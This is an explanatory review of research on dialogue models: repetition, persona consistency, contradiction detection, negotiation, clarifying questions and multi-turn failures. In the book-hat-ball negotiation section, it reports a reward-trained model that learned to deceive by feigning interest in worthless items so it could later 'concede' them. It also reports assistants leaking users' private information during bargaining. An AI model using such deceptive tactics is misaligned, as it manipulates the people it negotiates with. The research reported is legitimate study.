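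Suppose a reply so far reads "restart the laptop, then restart the", and the correct next word is "router". For simplicity, let the model choose among only three words. It computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities, and training moves the scores. An ordinary likelihood step moves them in proportion to +0.8 for "router", −0.5 for "laptop" and −0.3 for "printer". With the extra term and α = 1, the proportions become +1, −1 and 0. If we multiply these by a step size of 0.5, the probabilities change as follows:

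| Next word | Before | After a likelihood step | After an unlikelihood step |
|---|---|---|---|
| router (correct) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| laptop (unwanted) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| printer | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Ordinary training also makes "laptop" less probable, but only by making "router" more probable. The extra term lowers the probability of "laptop" directly and distributes the difference between the other two words.

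This version still trains the model only on text that people wrote. A second version has the model write its own continuation, then penalizes the words in any sequence it has repeated. The model therefore trains on its own output, which it does not do under teacher forcing. The table shows the share of four-word sequences in the model's continuations that were duplicates.

| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
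|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Penalty on human text and on the model's own | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The figure for human text was 0.6 percent. Perplexity got slightly worse, rising from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers judged the final model's text more natural than the original's in 82 percent of comparisons. When the original model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the final model's text in 59 percent, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers, however, preferred it in 83 percent.

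The experiment shows that two models with nearly equal perplexity can write very differently. It is weaker evidence that likelihood training causes the repetition, since a penalty can suppress a fault whatever caused it. Welleck and colleagues also found that even when the model was given human text, 62 percent of its top predictions were words that had appeared in the previous 128, compared with 49 percent of the words people wrote next. But a perfect model's top predictions would probably be repetitive too. Common words such as "the" are often the best single guess and have usually appeared already, just as "I don't know" can be the most probable single reply.

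### Many speakers in one model

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), which introduced the Persona-Chat collection, attributed the lack of a consistent personality to training on many dialogues, each with different speakers. If half the speakers in a collection are lawyers and half are doctors, a model that answers two questions about its job independently will contradict itself half the time.

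But mixed data causes this only if the model also misses the connection between the second question and the first answer. Each real speaker gives the same answer twice, so a model that predicts speakers well from the whole conversation will do so too. Early networks such as Vinyals and Le's lawyer-and-doctor model could easily miss the connection because their input included only one previous sentence.

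Likelihood training penalises a contradiction, but no more than a harmless difference in wording, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded word. If a speaker who has said she is a lawyer says "lawyer" again, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "doctor", which would be a contradiction, or to "attorney", which means the same thing.

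One remedy is to tell the model who is speaking. Li, Galley and Brockett (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, gave each speaker a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned with its other parameters. Human judges found the replies more consistent, and perplexity improved. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) attributes inconsistency to choosing replies by their likelihood under a model that cannot represent a speaker. The gain in perplexity suggests that the missing representation mattered more than the use of likelihood, because knowing the speaker helped the model predict replies, which is what likelihood training already rewards.

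### Labelling contradictions

To penalise contradictions separately, developers need examples of them. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built a large set from Persona-Chat. Crowdworkers reduced each of 10,832 character descriptions to a simple fact, such as "I, have pet, dog", and the researchers matched these facts to things people had said in the chats. They labelled two sentences as agreeing if they shared a fact, and as contradictory if one changed liking to disliking, short to tall, or three sisters to four. The dataset, Dialogue NLI, has about 310,000 training pairs, including neutral ones. It also counts unlikely combinations as contradictions, such as being a lawyer and being a doctor, even though a person could be both.

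Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used these pairs to extend the penalty to dialogue. (This is not the Li who studied generic replies and speaker vectors.) They addressed four faults, each time starting from a model they had trained on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit.

| Fault | Measure | Likelihood only | With penalty | Perplexity |
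|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from the conversation | Share of phrases copied | 11.3% | 3.5% | Almost unchanged |
| Repetition within an answer | Share of phrases repeated | 61.7% | 5.5% | 21.0 to 21.4 |
| Overuse of common words | Share of words from the commonest group | 49.1% | 43.0% | 11.4 to 12.5 |
| Contradiction | How often a neutral sentence was more probable than a contradictory one | 18% | 78% | 11.4 to 11.9 |

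People draw 40 percent of their words from the most common group. A stronger penalty brought the model to the same percentage, but its perplexity rose to 14.4 and its replies shared fewer words with the recorded replies.

Before training with the penalty, the model often gave contradictions a higher probability than neutral sentences. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to contradictions sharing many words with the statements they contradict. In one example, a speaker says they do not like running. The ordinary model slightly favoured the contradiction, giving "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9. After training with the penalty, the perplexity of "I love running" rose to 226.9 and that of "I despise running" fell to 9.4. The gain was smaller with a whole dialogue as context, where the neutral sentence was more probable than the contradiction 69.8 percent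 of the time, up from 36.8 percent.

These tests scored sentences that the researchers had prepared. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *I like fish, especially dolphins* that the tests did not measure how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies. To collect contradictions that depend on more than personal facts, they asked crowdworkers to continue existing conversations until one speaker contradicted themselves. Their dataset, DECODE, contains 17,713 such dialogues. They trained a detector on DECODE and used it to filter replies from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters.

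With sampled replies, filtering cut the share that the detector flagged as contradictory from 29.0 to 1.1 percent, but the share that human judges found contradictory fell only from 31.8 to 25.6 percent. The rates are high because half of the test cases came from points where a chatbot had contradicted itself. Most of the contradictions left after filtering were ones that the detector could not recognise. A training penalty based on labels has a similar limit, since it acts only on the kinds of contradiction that someone has labelled.

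### Consistency in recent models

Pipis and colleagues found that several models trained to follow instructions hardly looped. Severe loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often revisit earlier steps. The researchers gave these models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, which makes sampling favour the most probable words, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of responses and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37 percent. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

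Direct contradictions have become fairly rare even in small models. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues had three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters play students, patients and chat partners in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. An AI judge checked each line against the model's earlier lines and against its assigned character. In seven of the nine combinations of model and role, at least 90 percent of lines were consistent with the earlier ones. Fewer lines fit the assigned character, between 51 and 96 percent. For instance, simulated patients with depression tend to recover after a few turns.

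Close questioning exposes more problems. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) asked simulated people 50 questions, many of them follow-ups to earlier answers, and then repeated some of the first ones. None of the eight groups of simulated people scored as well overall as the 63 real people. The scores also counted evasive answers and false claims about the world, so contradictions account for only part of the gap.

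A written description of the character helps a model stay in character. In *ANIMASK* (2026), a test of role play in simulated stories, six models with such descriptions scored between 87 and 96 out of 100 on the character's knowledge, relationships and traits, and their scores did not typically decline over a full story. Without the description, a model inferred a character from the story so far and then drifted away from the intended one. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), however, found that models lost their assigned characters in long interactions and behaved increasingly like the same models with no character assigned. They stayed in character better when the conversation was about the character than when it was about a task.

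An assistant's default manner can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns. This activity stayed close to the usual assistant pattern in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own awareness.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in real coding sessions, some thousands of steps long. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real session, models were more likely to name a favourite than to say they had no preferences. In one long session, 17 of 23 models moved by at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale. The change appeared early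 and did not grow with length, and unrelated or shuffled sessions had a similar effect, so it was not a gradual loss of memory. The size of the change also depended on which AI model judged the answers. Across all 57 sessions, two judges' combined scores showed no clear average change.

### How much of this comes from likelihood training?

Pipis and colleagues' best evidence on loops comes from a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one. The small model looped in 30 percent of its responses and its teacher in 4 percent. A perfect imitator would have looped no more than the teacher, so the small model's loops came from failing to meet its training objective.

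The objective does affect what happens when a model fails. In the route-finding task, the examples moved forward with probability 0.7 and went back with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell which of five paths is correct maximizes likelihood by giving each path an equal share of the 0.7, or 0.14. Going back is then the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding goes back every time. Sampling breaks the loop but does not help the model identify the right path. In a version whose examples also included wrong paths, the sampled routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

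Further imitation can help a model stay in an assigned character if the data identifies the speakers. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public meetings and scored how recognisable each speaker's turns were. The score changed between early and late turns by an average of 0.128 for models that had only a prompt and 0.080 for models fine-tuned on real transcripts. However, the fine-tuned models did better in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

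Rewarding consistency directly may help more. Abdulhai and colleagues gave a Llama model a reward for each line that fitted its character. Its consistency rose by 58.5 percent in open conversation, 20.6 percent when playing a student and 37.6 percent when playing a patient, and it beat a version trained by imitation in all three settings. This supports the idea that likelihood gives consistency too little weight. However, the training conversations came from models that were often inconsistent, so the experiment is a poor test of how well imitating consistent people would work.

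Later training can also make models inconsistent. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the unrealistically cheerful patients partly to preference training, which favours a helpful and positive tone. In an extension of the *ContextEcho* tests in September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 moved by 1.20 points while OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly moved. Both models were first trained to predict the next token, so that objective alone cannot explain the difference.

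## Can a model that only imitates turns reach a goal through conversation?

A model that only imitates turns can reach a goal through conversation, but in most experiments a model trained or steered towards the goal does better. Some imitators fall short because they copy their examples badly, and others because the examples were poor. In the best-known experiment, goal-directed models lost most of their advantage when they talked with people.

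### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of crowdworkers divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) by typing messages to each other. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. Some items had value for both people, so they could not both score 10. Both scored 0 if they reported different deals at the end or gave up without a deal, which they could do after ten turns. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations.

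They trained a small recurrent network to predict every word of these negotiations and the final division. The network received the private values of the speaker it was imitating, so it had the main information behind that speaker's choices, unlike the help-desk model without the technician's log. The researchers then tried two ways of directing it towards a high score:

- **Reward training.** The network bargained with a fixed copy of itself. After each negotiation, training made its words more probable if it had scored above its running average, and less probable if it had scored below.
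- **Lookahead.** Before each turn, the system sampled 10 possible replies and simulated 5 complete continuations of each, with the network playing both sides. It sent the reply with the highest average score. Kulikov and colleagues' search also looked ahead, but it ranked conversations by their probability.

In one negotiation, a model with both additions bargained with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. The hats were worth 5 points each to the model, and the other items were worth nothing. Each book was worth 1 point to the person, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The model offered the ball in return for everything else, and the person refused. The model then offered to take only the hats, and the person accepted. The model scored 10 and the person 6.

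The opening demand had included four books that were worthless to the model, so dropping them looked like a concession. Lewis and colleagues found many cases of this tactic, which nobody had programmed. A model that only imitated people would seldom use it, because the people in the training data were generally honest.

The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as 0.

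| Version | Score against the imitator | Score with people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Lookahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Every goal-directed version scored much higher than imitation alone when its partner was the imitator. Only lookahead by itself raised the model's score with people. The version that combined goal-directed training and lookahead got better terms when it reached a deal (8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitator), but people often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to it. The simulated partner gave in more easily, so training and lookahead had not prepared the model for this. The combined version outscored its human partners, but mainly because they did so badly.

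### Why the imitator gave in

Lewis and colleagues describe the imitator as too willing to compromise. The behavior of the people it imitated doesn't fully explain this. Crowdworkers bargaining with each other reached a deal 80.1 percent of the time and averaged 6.0 points, so a perfect imitator should have scored about 6.0 with people, but this one scored 4.7. Most of the shortfall therefore arose because the model imitated people poorly, which is unsurprising for a small network trained on fewer than 6,000 examples.

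The way the system picked its words may also have contributed. There are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so acceptance is often the most probable single reply, as "I don't know" was for earlier chatbots. The researchers sampled words at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each word's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose every reply is a single word, and people accept 20 percent of the time and otherwise make one of 16 equally likely counter-offers, each with a probability of 0.05. Squaring gives 0.04 for acceptance and 16 × 0.0025 = 0.04 for all the counter-offers together, so the model would accept half the time.

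Reward training also had to preserve ordinary English. When both bargaining models learned at once, their language drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept the partner fixed. They also followed every four reward updates with one imitation update on the human negotiations. The resulting model predicted human messages only slightly worse than before, with a perplexity of 5.86 instead of 5.47. But it picked up the habit of opening with "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human data, messages that opened this way usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the model may have learned that the opening made its offers more likely to succeed.

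### Bargaining by newer models

Newer models also give in early, although their training includes much more than imitation. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that leading assistants often gave up a contested position after little resistance and revealed their users' private information. The researchers blame training that rewards assistants for being agreeable and open, though they did not isolate this cause.

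Hua and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on outcomes in six tasks, including dividing books, hats and balls. When the model acted as a buyer, 3 percent of its opening offers were below its target price before training, compared with 78 percent afterwards. Versions trained for a single task matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 models on new scenarios for that task.

The researchers then trained one model to match these specialists' word probabilities while it wrote its own side of each conversation. Within 60 training steps, the model had gained 92.6 percent of the specialists' average advantage. Copying another speaker's choices can therefore produce a good negotiator if that speaker negotiates well and can respond to the learner's own conversations, which old transcripts of people cannot do.

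Reaching a deal is a poor measure of success. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), reasoning models with no special training in bargaining closed at least 91.2 percent of their deals. A 30-billion-parameter buyer trained on bargaining outcomes closed deals about as often but got better terms, even compared with a trillion-parameter model.

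Outcomes can also determine which examples a model imitates. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had language models play *Deal or No Deal* against themselves, trained them to imitate the successful games, and repeated the process. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play and 2.5- to 6-fold with people. These gains are relative to the models before this training, so they don't show whether the method beats imitating human negotiators.

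### Guessing an unseen photograph

*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which both players have the same goal. One model sees a photograph and answers questions about it. The other sees only a one-sentence caption, asks ten questions, and after each answer estimates a list of numbers that describes the photograph. A separate image-recognition network supplies the correct list.

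Both models first learned to imitate people's conversations about photographs. The researchers then rewarded both for each question and answer:

reward = error in the estimate before the exchange − error after it

At first, the reward applied only to the last exchange, while the models imitated people in the first nine. Each further pass through the data moved one more exchange from imitation to reward.

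Reward training raised the correct photograph's percentile rank by more than 3 percent after ten exchanges. It also helped human readers identify the photograph. Shown 16 photographs, people ranked the correct one 3.70th on average after reading the imitators' dialogue and 2.73rd after reading the reward-trained models' dialogue.

The imitator tended to give safe answers such as "I can't see". The reward-trained model was more likely to commit to an answer, such as "It is hard to tell but I think it's black". Das and colleagues suggest that safe answers, like other generic replies, have a reasonable likelihood but don't help the partner. Reward training only slightly improved how well the model picked out the answers people had given, so the extra usefulness hardly showed up on a test of imitation.

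The experiment provides less evidence about the horizon. The rewards over a conversation add up to the total reduction in error, because the intermediate errors cancel. But the researchers found that crediting the whole conversation did not distinguish good exchanges from bad ones, so they trained each exchange on its own reward. A question would have earned nothing for preparing the way for a better one later. The improvement came from rewarding useful information, and perhaps from practice on the models' own dialogue, without any credit for long-term effects.

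### Poor imitation or poor examples?

In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) scored models on a scale that helps to separate these two causes. 0 is the worst possible result, 50 is the average in the training conversations, and 100 is the best possible. A perfect imitator should therefore score about 50.

Three of the tasks are conversations. In Twenty Questions, the model identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. In Guess My City, it can also ask open questions. In Car Dealer, it tries to sell a car at a high price. Language models wrote the training conversations and played the model's conversation partner, so the results don't show how well the methods work with people. All the trained models were versions of GPT-2.

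| Training | Twenty Questions | Guess My City | Car Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all conversations | 57.1 | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| Imitating only the most successful | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.8 |
| Reward, using recorded conversations (Monte Carlo) | 87.1 | 88.0 | 57.2 |
| Reward, using recorded conversations (ILQL) | 82.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 |
| Reward, using new conversations (PPO) | 72.9 | 49.9 | 50.5 |

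The Monte Carlo method learns to predict how much reward followed each point in a recording, then favours words with high predicted reward. ILQL has the same aim but bases its predictions partly on its own estimates for later words. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model hold new conversations and adjusts it based on the results.

In Twenty Questions, the imitator did slightly better than its examples, so their quality limited its performance. In Guess My City, it scored 20 points below its examples, so it failed to imitate them. PPO raised the score only to the level of the examples, while the Monte Carlo method scored far above them.

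In Car Dealer, ILQL scored within two points of plain imitation, and the best reward method scored only 2.4 points more than imitating the most successful conversations. This selective imitation also beat PPO in both Twenty Questions and Car Dealer. The table therefore supports reward training less strongly than Abdulhai and colleagues' summary does, which reports that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation across all tasks.

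GPT-4, given only a prompt and some examples, scored 95.7 in Twenty Questions and 92.3 in Guess My City, higher than any of the models trained for these games. The researchers suspect it benefited because a related model, GPT-3.5, had written the original conversations. In Car Dealer it scored 53.5, about the same as the better small models.

### How often do models check their understanding?

Reaching a conversation's goal often depends on grounding, such as Barbara's check on what Alan was asking. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and GPT-3.5 do this. They used 100 emotional support conversations, 100 English lessons and 100 appeals for charity. At every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled both versions.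 The table shows the percentage of messages with each label, with people first and GPT-3.5 second.

| | Emotional support | Teaching | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement only | 12.9 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1 / 0 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. The model also used them at different moments. Agreement between GPT-3.5 and the original speakers on follow-up questions averaged about 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But in emotional support conversations, agreement between two people was only about 0.375 across the three acts, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

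To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. Training it to imitate an assistant's replies had no measurable effect on its agreement with people. The assistant asked a question in only 11.8 percent of those training examples, so even a model that imitated them faithfully would have asked few questions.

Training on preferences then reduced agreement for all three acts. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred answers and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones, so training pushed the model away from asking them. The effect on frequency was less consistent, with follow-up questions falling from 20.0 to 16.0 percent of messages but acknowledgements rising from 12.1 to 19.1 percent. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, the acts became 7 to 12 percent less frequent on average, and agreement fell by about 40 percent.

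Prompting the model to ask more questions did not solve the problem. Instructions to clarify, follow up and show empathy raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions in emotional support from 10.8 to 42.3 percent of messages, about one and a half times the rate for people. The model's agreement with people on when to ask these questions improved, but was still low at 0.26.

### What do the logs of real assistants show?

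In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked at real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for or gave clarification in 6 percent of their turns, and the assistants did so in 2 percent of theirs. Users also made about 16 times as many follow-up requests as the assistants did.

These ratios compare users with assistants, who have different roles. To compare the chatbots with people in the same role, the study used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant and helps with tasks such as booking. Those people also clarified in only 2 percent of turns, so a model that imitated them perfectly would clarify no more often than the chatbots did. But the tasks differ, and a request to book a table may need less clarification than a request for a cover letter.

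Other differences are harder to explain by the role. Users corrected misunderstandings in 18 percent of their turns with the chatbots and 3 percent with the human assistants. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. Problems also tended to persist in the ChatGPT logs, where the chance that a user tried to fix a problem in a message was 12 percent at the start, but 30 percent if they had done so in their previous message. This may be partly because some requests are difficult throughout, so it does not prove that one failure causes the next.

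Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 opening requests, in which a model has to ask a follow-up question, ask for clarification, or answer. Guessing at random would score 33 percent, but models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23 percent. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed and 2 percent of the time when one was. The researchers labeled the correct responses using a model that forecast how users would continue. That model was only moderately accurate, so some of the labels are open to doubt, but wrong labels can hardly explain why the tested models almost never asked questions.

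### Can current models find out what they need?

By 2026, leading models could recognise that information was missing, but often stopped asking too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with a known number of missing facts. The models could request one fact per turn before answering. The test separately recorded whether a model had gathered enough facts to determine the answer and whether it then gave that answer.

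In the logic problems, models rarely judged wrongly that nothing was missing (0.6 percent of the time). But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model named exactly the right facts in more than 40 percent of the problems with two missing facts, or 20 percent of those with three. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only modestly. Their difficulty was in asking for the facts, since they solved the same problems when they received all of them.

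A poor first question often did little harm. If the second question was useful, 12 of 14 models gathered enough information almost as often as when the first was useful, differing by at most 5 percentage points. Persistence mattered more when more facts were missing. In medical problems, the order of questions also affected the final answer, even when the model had obtained every necessary fact.

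Some models produce reasonable questions but fail to use the answers. When Huang and colleagues gave different models the same completed game of Twenty Questions, stronger models identified the object more reliably. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) reports an extreme case from a version of Guess My City with 40 cities and yes-or-no questions. Without written reasoning or a list of the remaining cities, Qwen3-8B found the right city in 8 percent of games, compared with 94 percent with written reasoning.

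Identifying one of 40 equally likely cities takes log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits of information. Even without written reasoning, the model's questions yielded an average of 4.95 bits by the end of the game, enough to leave between one and two cities, but it usually failed to name the right one. The same trained network succeeded when it wrote out its reasoning, so its low score without reasoning does not show that it lacked the necessary knowledge after training.

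*BALAR* (2026) reports that on MediQ, an earlier medical test, leading models often answered less accurately when prompted to ask questions than when they answered immediately from partial information. Huang and colleagues add that a model with 30 billion parameters could answer roughly 60 to 70 percent of MediQ's cases from the opening information alone, so a high score on the test is weak evidence of the ability to ask questions.

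These models have had preference or reward training as well as imitation, so their failures are not direct evidence against next-utterance prediction. Training a model to ask better questions does not always help. Pedrozo and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on word games to seek information. Its questions yielded slightly more information each than the ordinary version's, 0.40 bits compared with 0.35, but it found the city slightly less often, in 78 percent of games compared with 81 percent.

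## Why do current assistants lose track when a request arrives in pieces?

Assistants lose track of a request that arrives in pieces partly because they answer too soon and then build on what they have written. Even when researchers blank out these early answers, assistants still do worse than when they receive the whole request in one message, so the early answers are not the only cause.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) describes current models as still mostly trained and tested on complete requests in a single turn. These assistants are no longer trained only to predict the next utterance, so imitation alone can't explain their failures. The failures are therefore evidence about single-turn training in general, whether it uses imitation or reward.

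### One request in five messages

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models normally receive as one complete request and split them into pieces. In a school maths problem from the 2025 preprint, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Four more messages say that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers after the fourth message will probably say three hours. The last message changes the answer to five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

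GPT-4o-mini played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation, so an assistant that asked about melting could get the piece about melting early. The conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the pieces ran out, and the assistant was scored on its best attempt. This scoring favours split requests, because a complete request allows only one attempt.

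As a control, the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message. If splitting the request had lost or garbled information, models would have done badly on the list too.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table shows the paper's published scores, averaged over the models. The scores are percentages of correct answers for the first four tasks and quality scores out of 100 for the last two.

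| Task | Complete request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

With the list, models kept 95 percent of their score on average, so lost information explains little of the drop.

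Laban and colleagues report an average drop of 39 percent, but they also write that performance fell from 90 to 65, which is 25 points. The 39 percent is a relative figure, calculated by dividing each model's score on split requests by its score on complete ones, task by task. These ratios average 61 percent. A fall from 90 to 65 is 28 percent in relative terms, so the change of unit explains only some of the difference. The conference version repeats both figures without identifying the models or tasks behind the 90 and 65, and its detailed results don't reproduce those two scores. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, the average fell from 84 to 49. The 39 percent is therefore the better figure to use.

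### Lost ability or lost reliability?

Models sample their words, so the same request can turn out differently each time. Laban and colleagues ran each one ten times and defined two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. The researchers conclude that models mostly become less reliable, not less able.

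This conclusion follows partly from how the measures are defined. On a task with a right answer, every run scores either 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in eight of its ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that succeeds in only two. A fall from ten successes to two therefore counts entirely as lost reliability. The result does show that models still solve most of the split problems some of the time, so they have not lost the ability altogether. This fits the researchers' advice that users start a new conversation with everything in one message.

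On 31 fairly complex requests, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points when the request came in one message to 49 when it came in two and 71 when it came in eight. Making the models' word choice as predictable as possible still left an unreliability of about 30 points, because small early differences grew over the conversation. Written reasoning didn't help either, as the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Their replies were also a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted.

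Laban and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that models propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts. Their summary that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover" is too strong as a general rule, since Huang and colleagues found that models often overcame a poor first question if they kept asking. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether an early answer caused a later failure or the problem was difficult to begin with.

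### Removing the assistant's own replies

Researchers can test the cause by removing the model's past replies from the conversation. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with maths problems split across turns in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the failures this prevented, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns, treating its own guess as evidence, as in the example of the prize and the frog.

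They also tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller models on real chatbot conversations, with GPT-5 as the judge. Shortening each past reply to one sentence often gave better answers than keeping it in full. Removing the replies made answers modestly worse, and removing the user's earlier messages as well made them much worse. Thirty-six percent of the messages could be answered without the conversation history.

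An AI judge found that an earlier reply had contaminated a later one in 14 percent of GPT-5.2's turns. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the contamination disappeared in all 96 of the contaminated turns they retested. This suggests that the content of the replies caused the contamination, not the length of the conversation. But the researchers retested only contaminated turns, and some of those might have been free of contamination on a second try even with the original replies.

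In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on nearly 3,000 split conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the requests had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.186 on average, so blanking out their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

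The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, both newer than any that Laban and colleagues tested. Luna lost the least from split requests (0.137), followed by Grok (0.164), while the older GPT-4o lost 0.193. OpenAI has released stronger models since Luna, so its current assistants may lose less.

The small average gain combines large gains and large losses. Blanking out the replies raised scores by 0.223 on calls to software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on Python functions, probably because earlier code is useful to build on. It also lowered the average score of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, by 0.149. On tasks with right and wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Because the edit removed good replies as well as bad ones, the gain of 0.027 does not measure how much harm bad replies do. Length again made no difference. In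 a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original raised scores by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version.

### Finding the reply that went wrong

A better remedy would remove only the harmful parts of the history. Li and colleagues looked for such parts in 237 conversations that had gone badly by blanking out one reply at a time. In 64 percent of the conversations, at least one edit improved the result. But they tried about six edits per conversation, and repeating the same edit did not always give the same result, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

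Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, propose a way to estimate where a misunderstanding happened. Suppose a user asks for a direct flight that costs under €200 and leaves "not before 6 p.m.," but the assistant notes the time as "before 6 p.m." The user rejects the assistant's suggestion, which shows that something is wrong but not what. The method considers every other flight the user might want and checks which notes would rule it out. Suppose 8 flights conflict only with the note about time, 1 only with the note about price, and 1 only with the note about direct flights. If exactly one note is wrong and the user is equally likely to want any of the ten flights, the probability that the note about time is wrong is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent.

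The assistant then drops a note that is very likely wrong, asks the user to confirm one that is only doubtful, and otherwise carries on. Across four kinds of task, this method needed 46 to 79 percent fewer extra exchanges after a failed suggestion than the best alternative tested. It requires a list of everything the user might want, which is realistic for flights but not for most open conversation.

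### Trouble combining the pieces

After Li and colleagues' edit, the conversation contained all of the user's information and none of the model's mistakes, but the model still did much worse than with a complete request. The remaining difference was that the information was spread over several messages. Laban and colleagues noticed that models focus most on the first and last messages and tend to neglect those in between. When the simulated user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, results improved by 15 to 20 percent but were still worse than with a complete request.

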